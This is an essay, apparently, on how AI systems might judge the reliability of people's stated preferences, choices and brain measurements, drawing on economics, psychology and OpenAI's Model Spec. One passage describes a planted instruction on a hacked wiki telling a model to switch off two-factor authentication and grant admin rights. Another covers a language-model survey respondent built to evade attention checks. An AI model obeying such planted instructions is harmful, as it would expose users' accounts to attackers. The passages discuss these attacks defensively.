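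What a speaker gains depends on the answer as well as the setting. A job applicant who tells a recruiter that she enjoys working weekends may be saying so to get the job. If she says she can never work them, she hurts her own chances, so a checker should probably believe her. A rule that discounted everything people say in job interviews would discount that answer too.

People who answer in private and have no motive to mislead may still have no preference to report. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which did not exist. About a third offered an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. A familiarity condition could require interviewers to ask this first, or accept only questions about choices similar to those the person has already faced.

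Consequences are the hardest of the four factors to put into a rule. People may answer carelessly when their answers have no consequences, but they have a reason to slant answers that do. The most useful condition is that the answer has consequences and the speaker does best by telling the truth. Economists have found ways to arrange this in some cases.

### Armstrong's detector for lies about values

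Another approach is to judge the statement itself. In *using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong begins by noting that most people have seen someone claim a value they plainly lack, and have noticed the grimace or the hesitation. These signs are puzzling because his proof with Mindermann implies that no one could ever check such a claim from behaviour.

He answers that people carry a model of their own values, that this model defines those values, and that they reuse it to interpret others. A person's own values therefore feel like facts to them, and misreporting those values causes the same reactions as misreporting a fact.

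If he is right, developers can train a detector on factual lies and use it on claims about values, where they lack labels. They can check whether someone lied about where they were on Tuesday, but they have no reliable way to label whether someone cares about the poor. The plan works only if the detector is accurate on facts and that accuracy carries over to values.

People are bad at detecting even ordinary lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges who tried to distinguish lies from truths without special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

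Detection at those rates is even less useful when lies are rare. Suppose one in ten statements about values is a lie and a checker is as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's average judge. Out of 1,000 statements, it would correctly flag 47 of the 100 lies and wrongly flag 351 of the 900 truths. Only about 12% of the flagged statements would be lies, barely more than the 10% overall. Discounting all of them would throw away a lot of good evidence.

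Language models have not obviously done better when simply asked to judge whether people are lying. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (David Markowitz and Timothy Levine, 2025) reports twelve studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash made such judgments. It did best on statements about feelings towards friends, which are fairly close to statements of value. It judged 57.7% of those correctly and leaned towards believing the speakers. With people questioned about cheating, it leaned the other way and judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. A detector like that has learned something about the settings in which people speak, which a written condition could state more explicitly. The model dates from 2024, though, and current ones may be considerably better.

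Training on labelled examples helps more, but the gain may not carry over to other kinds of text. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (2023), Riccardo Loconte and colleagues fine-tuned versions of FLAN-T5, a small language model, on three collections of genuine and false statements: memories, plans, and personal opinions on subjects such as abortion. When the model was trained and tested on opinions, it classified about 80% of them correctly. When it was trained on two collections and tested on the third, its accuracy fell close to chance.

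That experiment comes close to testing Armstrong's assumption, since one version trained a detector on memories and plans and applied it to opinions. The result is evidence against the assumption, but it is not conclusive. The detector used only written text, whereas Armstrong had faces and hesitations in mind, and a larger model might find signs of lying that the three kinds of text share. Before using such a detector on values, developers would at least need to show that it transfers to opinions, which they can do only where they know which opinions are sincere.

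### People who believe their own flattering answers

The commenter objects that many people sincerely believe they are kind or love animals, and overlook their own behavior that contradicts this. The objection would apply even to a detector that carried over perfectly.

In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked Cornell students to predict whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity sale. Of the students, 83% expected to buy at least one, but only 43% did. Some may have been trying to impress the researchers, but many probably believed what they said. They were much more accurate about their fellow students, predicting that 56% would buy a flower. For questions with a flattering answer, a system might learn more by asking people what others like them would do, though it would learn about the group rather than any one member.

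The strength of the objection depends on the theory of preference. If a person's model of their own values defines those values, as Armstrong holds in his post, someone who sincerely thinks of herself as an animal lover does value animals in that sense. Her conduct shows that she fails to act on the value, or that other values outweigh it. The commenter considered her conduct better evidence of what she values. The objection is stronger if the basic unit is the partial preference, as in Armstrong's later work, because she may describe herself as an animal lover but never compare two meals by what happened to the animals. Her sincere self-description would then be poor evidence of the comparisons she makes.

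Sincere statements can also rest on false beliefs about the world. In his 2019 agenda, Armstrong imagines someone who wants to date a particular person because they think it would make them happy and respected. If they are wrong, the AI should treat happiness and respect as their preferences and steer the speaker away from the date. A lie detector would not flag the statement, so a checker would need evidence about the speaker's reasons to find the mistake.

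Another comment on the lying proposal was that "I value animals" gives a listener almost no information, because hardly anyone would deny it. "I value animals more than economic growth" is more informative because it specifies what the speaker would give up. A reliability condition could require statements in this form, which are also easier to compare with the speaker's choices.

### Hypothetical answers and paid ones

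For decades, economists have compared what people say they would pay for something with what people pay when the sale is real. In *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, James Murphy and colleagues (2005) collected 28 studies that used the same method to measure both values. In the median comparison, the hypothetical value was 1.35 times the real one, though a few gaps were far larger.

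Dividing every hypothetical price by 1.35 would correct the median comparison but leave many others badly wrong, and it would not help with statements that contain no price. Offers in real purchases can also mislead, because a customer who expects to haggle will name less than she would pay. People may also overstate the value of a new park if they expect their answers to help get it built without raising their own taxes.

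In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that removes a customer's reason to misstate how much she would pay. She names the highest price she would pay for a slice of cake, and then a machine draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at or below hers, she buys the cake at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps her money.

Suppose the cake is worth $3 to her. Naming $4 instead of $3 changes the outcome only if the machine draws a price between the two, and then she pays more than the cake is worth to her. If she names $2, she misses a bargain whenever the price falls between $2 and $3, and otherwise the outcome is the same. So she can't do better than naming $3.

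Rules that reward the truth work only if the speaker understands them. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Timothy Cason and Charles Plott (2014) gave people a card and asked them to name a selling price under rules that rewarded naming its true value. The experimenters knew the right answer because they had set that value themselves, by promising to buy the card back for $2. Most participants did not name $2 at the first attempt, and many behaved as if they would receive the price they named. A reliability condition should therefore require both rules that reward the truth and evidence that the speaker understood them.

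Opinions on questions such as euthanasia can't be tested with a real sale. For these questions, Dražen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) proposes a scoring rule that works without knowing the correct answers. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Each answer scores ln(x/y), where x is the share of people who gave it and y is the geometric average of the shares people predicted. If 30% of customers say they prefer cake and the average prediction was 20%, cake scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. If the other 70% say they prefer fruit and the average prediction was 80%, fruit scores about −0.13. People also get points for accurate predictions.

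The rule works because people treat their own taste as slight evidence about everyone else's. Someone who likes cake therefore expects other people to underestimate how common cake lovers are, so she expects "cake" to score best. Prelec proved that honesty gives the best expected score when everyone else is honest too, provided the group is large enough and some assumptions about people's shared background beliefs hold.

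Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) tested the scoring rule in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some participants that truthful answers would increase a donation to a charity of their choice. The share who admitted to falsifying data was 0.6% in the ordinary survey and 1.7% with the scoring rule. The higher figure probably reflects more honest answers, since few people would falsely confess to fraud, but nobody knew the true rate. The rule scores each person against a group, so it suits surveys and panels of raters better than conversations between a personal assistant and its only user.

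### Careless respondents and artificial ones

These incentives work only if the respondent reads the question. In *Identifying Careless Responses in Survey Data* (2012), Adam Meade and Bartholomew Craig classified as careless 10 to 12% of undergraduates who completed a long survey for course credit. To detect careless respondents, researchers look for contradictory answers, long runs of the same answer and impossibly fast completion, or include questions with only one sensible answer.

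Careless answers do not always cancel out as random noise would. In a 2022 opt-in online survey, the Pew Research Center asked people whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12 per cent of adults under 30 said yes. Respondents who click "yes" to everything can make a very rare preference look fairly common, and surveying more people in the same way makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

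Survey questions designed to catch careless respondents are now much less useful for confirming that a respondent is human. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Sean Westwood (2025) built an artificial respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. He calculated that 10 to 52 artificial responses would have been enough to reverse the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 American presidential election.

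Passing an attention check shows that a respondent processed the question, but the respondent, until recently nearly always a person, may now be a language model. Repeating or rewording a question has the same weakness, since a language model can give consistent answers that reflect no person's opinions. A written condition for trusting survey answers would therefore have to cover where they came from, such as whether the researchers recruited the respondents themselves and have independent reason to think each is a real person. The more a survey relies on an anonymous online panel, the less passed checks and consistent answers should count in its favour.

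### OpenAI's rule for reading instructions

Companies whose models act for users cannot wait for these problems to be solved. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that person values (revision of 29 October 2026). This is a normative assumption in commercial use, and it gives what people say priority over whatever the model might infer from other evidence.

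OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published seven months before the revision, gives reasons for writing such rules down. One is that a model has only the current interaction to go on, which rarely reveals the user's full situation or intent. OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone cannot determine which trade-offs between values are right, so a more capable model would still need guidance. It adds that people could not debate this guidance if all of it were left to the model's judgment.

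Some limits on instructions apply even when the instructions are reliable evidence of what a person wants. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes five levels of authority. No instruction in a conversation can override the top level, and only OpenAI sets the second. Developers can change the third, users can explicitly set aside the fourth, and the fifth gives way when the context makes a different wish clear. A model that refuses to help build a bomb is applying one of the upper levels, even if the user clearly wants the bomb.

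Other provisions address what a user's words show about what the user wants. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case where a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but the model may not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

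OpenAI's Spec also warns against the opposite error, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may predict that they will regret it and can raise the point, but it may not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. Similarly, if a checker flagged the user's words as unreliable, the model would ask the user about them before discounting them. That is a sensible precaution when the checker may be wrong, but it relies on the user's answer, which may be unreliable too, and a model could phrase its question to get the answer it expects.

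The speaker's identity matters too. By default, models should ignore instructions that appear inside web pages and documents. Clubic gives the example of a model told to apply the security rules on a company's internal wiki, where it finds an order to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. Someone may have hacked the page, so the model should stop and ask. It should also stop if a supplier's bank details change between invoices, even when the user has authorised routine payments. Both are fairly ordinary reliability checks that don't require the model to detect a lie from its wording.

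The new version has a section on using memory and other context. 日本時事新聞 reports that models must separate what users said from what the model inferred. The cases below show how much weight earlier evidence gets. They come from Clubic, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

| Earlier evidence | New request | What OpenAI wants the model to do |
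|---|---|---|
| The user said that predictable hours matter | Compare some job offers | Use that priority, show that it is doing so, and allow corrections |
| The user said "I'm a committed Democrat" | Explain a Supreme Court decision | Give the arguments on both sides |
| An old restaurant order mentions a severe peanut allergy | Order chicken pad Thai | Ask whether to add a note about the allergy |
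| The user asked for help to avoid impulsive orders of sweets | Order a lava cake | Ask whether this is a deliberate exception |
| The same request about sweets | Order cupcakes for a child's class | Order them without asking |

The Democrat's remark is probably true, but it is poor evidence that she wants slanted news. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI is more relaxed about style and, according to Infobae, treats feedback and context as evidence of how each user likes answers written. A wrong guess about tone does little harm and the user will notice it, while someone who gets one-sided news may never find out.

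In the allergy case, the model has good evidence, but the user gave that information to a restaurant, so the request for permission is partly about privacy. thezvi found the example odd, since a person with a severe peanut allergy would be unlikely to order pad Thai from a place chosen at random. thezvi also complained more broadly that many of the new examples give a model little help in difficult cases, because several considerations already support their answers. This matters for a checker too, because a model can match its designers' answers on every easy example and still have learned a different rule.

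OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so these cases describe intended behaviour. Part of the Spec also rests on stated preferences. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and made changes where they did not. The conditions for trusting survey answers apply to this survey too.

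The lava cake is the hardest case in the table because the user has given two conflicting instructions and may have meant both. OpenAI's default is to follow the later one once the user confirms it. This assumes that a confirmation at the moment of ordering is better evidence of what the user wants than a request made in advance, but the reverse may be true for a customer who distrusts herself around cake. thezvi would let people make firmer commitments, so that someone who asked for protection from their own impulses would at least find it considerably harder to undo that request.

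## When to trust what people choose

A customer asks an assistant on Monday to keep her off sweets, then orders a lava cake on Friday. Conflicting choices like these are a problem for economists, who traditionally judge whether a policy makes someone better off by what that person would choose. One well-developed approach is to record the conditions in which she made each choice and check whether any of them is a reason to ignore that choice, without trying to find out what she truly wants.

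### Choices and their conditions

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes every decision by its set of available options, X, and its ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the setting, such as the time of the choice, the way a menu presents the options, or which option is the default. It may affect what a person chooses, but someone judging what is best for that person would treat it as irrelevant. Moving the fruit in front of the cake on a dessert counter changes d but not X, so it creates a different choice situation.

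Analysts have to decide which features are conditions of the choice and which are part of the option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the choice. A red car is still red if a friend picks it, so colour is part of the option. But "cake chosen by the customer on Friday" is no longer available if an assistant chooses, so the day of the choice is a condition. They treat hunger as part of the option, because cake is a different experience for a hungry person. Analysts may draw the line in different places, and the method then lets them see why they disagree.

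Their central definition replaces "preferred" with "unambiguously chosen". They write xP\*y to mean that the person unambiguously chooses x over y or, roughly, that "y is never chosen when x is available". More exactly, xP\*y holds if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation that counts and whose options include both x and y, where C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in a given situation. The person doesn't have to choose x every time. A customer who takes yoghurt whenever she can, and fruit otherwise, still unambiguously chooses fruit over cake, because she never takes cake when there is fruit.

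This relation can't be circular. Suppose fruit beat cake, cake beat yoghurt and yoghurt beat fruit. If all three were on one tray, each would have a rival that ruled it out, and the customer could choose nothing. That contradicts the theory's assumption that she is willing to choose something from every set. The argument depends on what she would choose from all three, because choices between pairs alone can form a circle. A real purchase record won't contain every combination, so a checker would need a model to predict the missing choices.

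Bernheim and Rangel also proved that any rule that ranked more options than theirs would sometimes overrule a choice the person had made. But never overruling a choice means leaving many options unranked. Someone might take strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but walk away from a display of thirty. Their choices then don't settle whether strawberry jam or no jam is better for them.

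The same happens with prices. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. If one person gave both answers, Bernheim and Rangel's method would conclude only that the mug was worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to that person.

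Bernheim and Rangel argue that if the lava cake customer says which of her two choices to respect, she is making a third choice under its own conditions. If she makes it on Monday, she is again deciding at a distance from the cake, so her answer can't show whether people decide better at a distance. Asking her to confirm when she orders, as OpenAI's default does, doesn't settle the question either, because she then decides with the cake close at hand.

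### Excluding suspect choices

The relation ranks more options when fewer situations count. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a situation if the person misperceived the options in it. This rule is in effect a reliability condition for choice. People can misperceive their options because they noticed only some of them, forgot a relevant fact, misjudged the consequences or learned too slowly from experience.

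In Bernheim and Rangel's example, a person chooses x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is written. The table uses desserts for x and y and adds a third situation.

| Situation | Options | Description | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fruit, cake | Aloud | Fruit |
| 2 | Fruit, cake | Partly aloud, partly in writing | Cake |
| 3 | Fruit, cake, yoghurt | Aloud | Yoghurt |

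If all three situations count, fruit and cake are unranked, because the customer took fruit in the first and cake in the second. But if the room was dark in the second situation, she probably couldn't read the written part, so that situation no longer counts. In the other two, fruit is available and she never takes cake, so fruit is unambiguously chosen over cake. Excluding the first situation instead would reverse the ranking.

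Whether the exclusion is justified therefore depends on the reason for it. Bernheim and Rangel would also accept an eye specialist's statement that she was blind, or a brain scan showing damage to her visual processing. None of this evidence is about dessert, so a checker could use it without already knowing what she wants.

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, builds on this idea to define a mistake by two conditions. The person must have misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with information they had, and they must prefer another available option when they do understand. This avoids the circularity that arises when economists define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, then infer those preferences from choices that were not mistakes, as they often do.

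For example, Norma has looked inside a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. Later she picks the yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. Her choice may still be right, since she might like pears better than apples. The choice is a mistake if she would take the red box after looking again.

Investigators can look for misunderstandings by testing whether people grasp an idea that the decision depends on, or by tracking their eyes to see whether they overlook options far down a list. They can also ask Norma what she thinks is in the boxes before she chooses. Regret is weaker evidence. If she says afterwards that she wishes she had taken the apples, her tastes may have changed, but if she says she thought the box contained bananas, she has identified the error. A checker would therefore learn more from a returns form that asks customers why they are sending something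 back than from the return alone.

Bernheim and Rangel use neuroscience to argue that addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. If so, choices made around those cues rest on badly processed information, and commitments made beforehand are a better guide to what the person wants.

Bernheim also limits which choices an economist may exclude. Suppose someone claims that Norman, who never orders salad, really prefers it but orders other things out of habit. If no setting would get Norman to order salad, Bernheim sees no reason to believe the claim. A checker that followed this principle would need at least one situation, free of the supposed distortion, in which the person chose differently. This is harder for people with severe dementia, because nearly all their choices may be unreliable. Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose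 decision-making is unimpaired.

Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with following the majority of a person's choices and treating the rest as noise, as a system trained on purchase records might. The count depends on how finely somebody divides up the situations, and people may decide best in conditions that rarely occur. For example, a customer may have bought forty insurance policies online in a hurry and two after an adviser explained them, and the two could be better evidence of what she wants.

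If the evidence for excluding a situation is thin, they would call it provisionally suspect and work out the result with and without it. A checker could do the same and report when its conclusion depends on a disputed exclusion.

### Bets that reveal mistaken beliefs

Sometimes a person's choices show that they have misunderstood something. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) imagine a bet on the next toss of a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $1 with probability 0.55, and a correct bet on tails wins $1 with probability 0.45. A woman who has just seen six heads bets on tails. If she only wants the better chance of winning, she must think the chance of tails is above 55%. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

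Köszegi and Rabin find it far-fetched that someone bets against streaks because she enjoys it and is willing to pay for it. Her choices can't rule this explanation out, but it would make her other choices much harder to interpret. Suppose that after six heads she would rather get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and after six tails she wants the reverse. If she believes the fallacy that streaks are likely to end, she is attaching blueberries to the result she expects, so she likes them better. If she just enjoys certain bets, an observer can't learn from these choices which fruit she prefers. A checker with a good theory of the fallacy could therefore correct for the error and keep evidence it would otherwise discount.

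The theory has to identify the right error, though. In another of their examples, a pregnant woman plans to give birth without anaesthetic, predicts that she will, and then asks for it during labour. Her later choice is the one to trust if she could not imagine the pain beforehand, but her plan is the better evidence if she wanted a natural birth throughout and lost her resolve. Köszegi and Rabin expect that economists could find further predictions to distinguish these explanations. Until someone finds them, a checker could flag the conflict but could not determine which choice to discount.

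Choices also cannot show how people feel when somebody else decides for them. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) describes a man who splits a prize equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize. Asking whether he would like to hand over the decision doesn't help, because he would still feel responsible for the outcome. An AI agent that acts for a user also decides on someone else's behalf, so it has to assume that the user would want it to choose what the user would have chosen.

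### Who may call a choice a mistake

Infante and colleagues object to what they call preference purification, the common practice of treating inconsistent choices as errors and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that it depicts each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that economists have not explained how that inner agent would reason its way to consistent preferences.

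Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who takes either cream cake or fruit, depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe but has perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine which is better overall, and he still feels drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently. They argue that he breaks no rule of reasoning if he acts on that feeling. Removing all of Joe's errors might therefore leave his choices just as dependent on the display.

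If Infante and colleagues are right, a checker needs evidence beyond inconsistency to conclude that somebody has made a mistake. They accept that such evidence sometimes exists, for example when a confusing tariff leads a household to pay more for identical electricity. The tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but there is no comparable way to rank cake and fruit.

Bernheim and Rangel's relation can handle Joe's case because it leaves cake and fruit unranked. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, agrees that this part of their method needs no inner rational agent, but he objects to the exclusions. Although he does not dispute the verdict on Norma's boxes, he rejects the reasoning in an experiment on compound interest by Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi.

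In that experiment, participants valued pairs of identical investments, one described by its final payout and the other by its rate of return. For example, $100 that becomes $201 after twelve years is the same investment as $100 at 6% compound interest for twelve years. If participants who misunderstood compound interest valued the two differently, the researchers treated the valuation based on the payout as correct.

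Sugden replies that payouts and rates of return are like two languages, and neither is more correct than the other. An untrained investor may never work out a payout, so there may be no false belief to correct. He thinks it is elitist to infer that people make everyday mistakes because they don't know the mathematics economists use. According to Sugden, *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers that Bernheim's method corrects only errors of fact or logic, never a person's judgment about what matters to them.

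Asking participants what they expect the particular investment to pay would help to settle this. A participant who said that $100 at 6% would grow to $172 in twelve years, which is the result with simple interest, would have a false belief about the payout, and that would be a strong reason to exclude her valuation. If she had no figure in mind, Sugden's objection would be much harder to answer, even if she had failed a test on compound interest.

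Other philosophers disagree about how broadly the criticism applies. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck, 2023) defends purification by treating rationality as structural, which avoids the need for an inner rational agent. Thoma (2020) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands Sugden's criticism.

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) adds an objection to purification that doesn't depend on an inner agent. Suppose someone is torn between a small flat near work and a large one near the woods. Even if rationality requires her to have a definite preference, there may be no fact about which preference she should have until she makes up her mind. A system that calculates her "true" preference before then would be making it up. The objection seems to apply to Beck's version too, because there may be several ways to make a person's preferences consistent. Thoma notes that Bernheim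 and Rangel avoid the problem by allowing options to stay unranked.

A checker could also let people set the standard for their own mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid participants to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the rule. These revisions may still reflect the conditions in which people made them, since someone who has just endorsed a rule may feel some pressure to obey it. But a checker that used this method would at least apply the person's own standard.

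### Clickbait and the people who label it

Social media companies interpret too many choices to investigate each one. Armstrong imagines a company that wants to show its users less clickbait. Its programmers collect some examples, look at how people engage with them, and train a neural network to find posts that attract similar engagement. They label the clearest cases, retrain the network and repeat. They may also inspect the network, remove features that look irrelevant, and occasionally audit the results.

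Armstrong thinks this could work, but someone has to recognise clickbait at almost every stage. He defines clickbait roughly as something a person is likely to click on but wouldn't really want to see. The company can measure how likely people are to click, but a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann implies that clicks alone can't establish what people want to see. The programmers therefore rely on their own assumptions about what people want, even when they think they are only fixing bugs.

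Unlike a cat in a picture, clickbait has no fairly objective definition to check the labels against. Armstrong says that programmers can often rely on their own judgment, because their assumptions mostly match users' assumptions. He expects problems when programmers and users differ, or when the network is given new kinds of posts and someone has to fix it by adding more assumptions.

A clickbait label works like one of Bernheim and Rangel's exclusions, but without a stated reason. Instead of a bare label, the company could ask its labellers for a reason, such as that the headline promised something the article didn't contain. A user who clicked on that headline misunderstood the option, and researchers could check this by asking users what they had expected to read. A user who clicks on celebrity gossip and gets what they expected has made no such error, even if the programmers consider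 the gossip worthless.

### Engagement and what users endorse

Many platforms use engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, to decide what to show users next. Users may not endorse all of this behaviour when they think about it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a platform whose only goal is to benefit its users but which can observe only their engagement. In their model, each user has an impulsive side, which keeps consuming content that is hard to put down, and a reflective side, which considers whether staying is worthwhile.

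In this model, long sessions can mean that users value the content or that they can't stop. Making the content more compulsive may steadily raise engagement until a user's reflective side decides to quit the platform. Until then, a well-meaning company would see only rising engagement. But maximising engagement serves users well if the content that holds them longest is also the content they value most.

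In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman found a gap of this kind in four months of records from an online DVD rental service. Customers kept films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, longer than films they wanted to watch, such as action films. They were also more likely to return two films in the reverse order if they had rented the more worthy one first. The effect was small, though, and the difference in how long they kept the two kinds of film shrank as customers gained experience.

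The gap appears to be larger for social media. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports an experiment in which some participants could limit their own future screen time. Having this option substantially reduced their use. Using an economic model, the paper estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Calling these self-control problems assumes that the limits people set are better evidence of what they want than their scrolling is. Bernheim and Rangel would count both as evidence and leave the question open, unless someone could show that users had misunderstood something either when they set the limits or when they scrolled.

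How people make a choice can also affect what an algorithm learns from it. *Automating Automaticity* (Amanda Agan, Diag Davenport, Jens Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) compared two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. People react to posts in the News Feed fairly automatically, but think more carefully about whom to add as a friend. News Feed was less likely to show people posts by friends from another racial or religious group, while the study detected no such bias in the algorithm that suggests new friends. The two algorithms differ in other ways, but in a laboratory experiment, more automatic choices also led to more biased algorithms. A reliability condition could therefore give hurried reactions less weight than deliberate choices.

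Another approach is to tie engagement to a signal whose meaning is clearer. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021), Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt treat the value of a post to a user as a hidden quantity that clicks, likes and replies reflect imperfectly. They choose an anchor, a signal whose relation to value the designers are willing to assume. On Twitter they used the "See less often" option, assuming that people who selected it did not value what they saw.

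An anchor can be informative even if people rarely use it. Suppose users select "See less often" for 2 in every 1,000 posts they click on and 1 in every 1,000 posts they like. If users are equally likely to select the option for an unwanted post whether they clicked on it or liked it, unwanted posts must be twice as common among the clicks as among the likes. That condition may fail, for example if people who like a friend's dull post out of politeness are also too polite to ask for fewer such posts. Milli and her co-authors applied their model to data from millions of users, but could assess only qualitatively how well it captured value. The model's advantage over clickbait labels is that its main normative assumption is explicit, so others can challenge it.

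In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Micah Carroll, Yike Wang and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users directly about posts that the platform's engagement-based algorithm had picked for them and about the most recent posts from accounts they followed. Of the political posts that the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of the recent ones, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%.

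Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political posts. Engagement was a reasonable guide to what they said they wanted on most subjects but a poor one on politics, so a checker that flagged all engagement as unreliable would have discounted a lot of good evidence. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced anger and hostility, but it may have shown people more posts that agreed with their existing views. The survey answers could also be misleading, because some people may enjoy angry political posts but prefer not to admit it. Their clicks would then be the better evidence of what they want.

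## When to trust brain measurements

A brain scan can have the same faults as the evidence researchers want it to check, because they learn what brain activity means by comparing it with what people say and choose. For example, a Twitter user might say in a survey that she dislikes angry political posts but keep clicking on them. A scan might seem like a way to find out which to believe, because she can choose her words and may click out of habit, but has little direct control over blood flow in her brain. Researchers would still have to interpret that blood flow using what people say and choose.

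### From blood flow to preference

Most of this research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen a few seconds after nerve cells become more active. The two most important areas are the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum. Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015), in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, note that activity in these areas had tracked the value people put on food, daily activities and charitable donations, among other things. Some neuroscientists had even proposed that all human valuation might show up there.

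Treating brain activity as evidence of preference requires two assumptions. The factual assumption is that the activity indicates the same thing in a new case as it did when researchers compared it with people's choices. The normative assumption is that whatever the activity tracks counts as a preference. For example, a smoker's ventral striatum may respond strongly to a picture of a cigarette, but the scan can't show whether the craving is a preference or an error.

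The factual assumption is risky because a brain area can become active for several reasons, such as novelty. Inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain area is called reverse inference. Suppose an area becomes active 80% of the time when a person wants what they see, and 40% of the time when they don't. If they want half of what they see, there is a 67% chance that they want an item when the area is active. If they want only one item in ten, the chance falls to 18%.

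*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) tested whether brain activity could predict choices that people did not yet know they would make. Participants in a scanner looked at pictures of 100 snacks, three times each. They had fasted for four hours and knew they would have to eat some of one snack afterwards, but nobody had told them they would choose between snacks. They then chose one snack from each of 50 pairs.

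For each of 17 participants, the researchers fitted a model to all but two of the pairs and used it to predict the choices in the remaining two. They kept the test snacks out of the training data because the model might otherwise learn to recognise the brain's response to a particular snack, such as crisps, rather than its response to food the person likes.

The predictions beat chance for nine of the 17 participants, with 68% accuracy. For the other eight they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' predicted accuracy was the same for both groups, averaging about 73%. Smith and colleagues looked for differences in attention, strength of preference and head movement that might explain the failures, and found none. A reliability condition for this method would therefore have to require testing it on each person.

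Averaging over people improved the predictions. The average brain response of 27 participants correctly predicted 73% of the time whether a snack's average rating would fall above or below the median.

Asking people seems to work better, at least for ordinary goods. In the snack experiment, participants chose the snack they rated higher in 85 to 90% of pairs. *When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) reports a similar result for crowdfunding projects. Participants' ratings predicted their funding choices with 86.4% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for activity in selected brain areas. Combining the two gave 85.7%, so the brain data did not improve accuracy.

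In both studies, participants gave their ratings after choosing and may have adjusted the ratings to match their choices. Even so, a brain scan is of little use to a checker when the person can answer a question and has no reason to mislead.

### When the survey and the scanner disagree

Brain measurement would be more useful where nobody can observe a choice. Smith and colleagues cite pristine coastlines, whose value economists estimate with surveys. Some critics object that nobody could check a prediction about such a case. Smith and colleagues reply that if the link between brain activity and choice holds across a wide enough range of goods, researchers can reasonably extend it to others.

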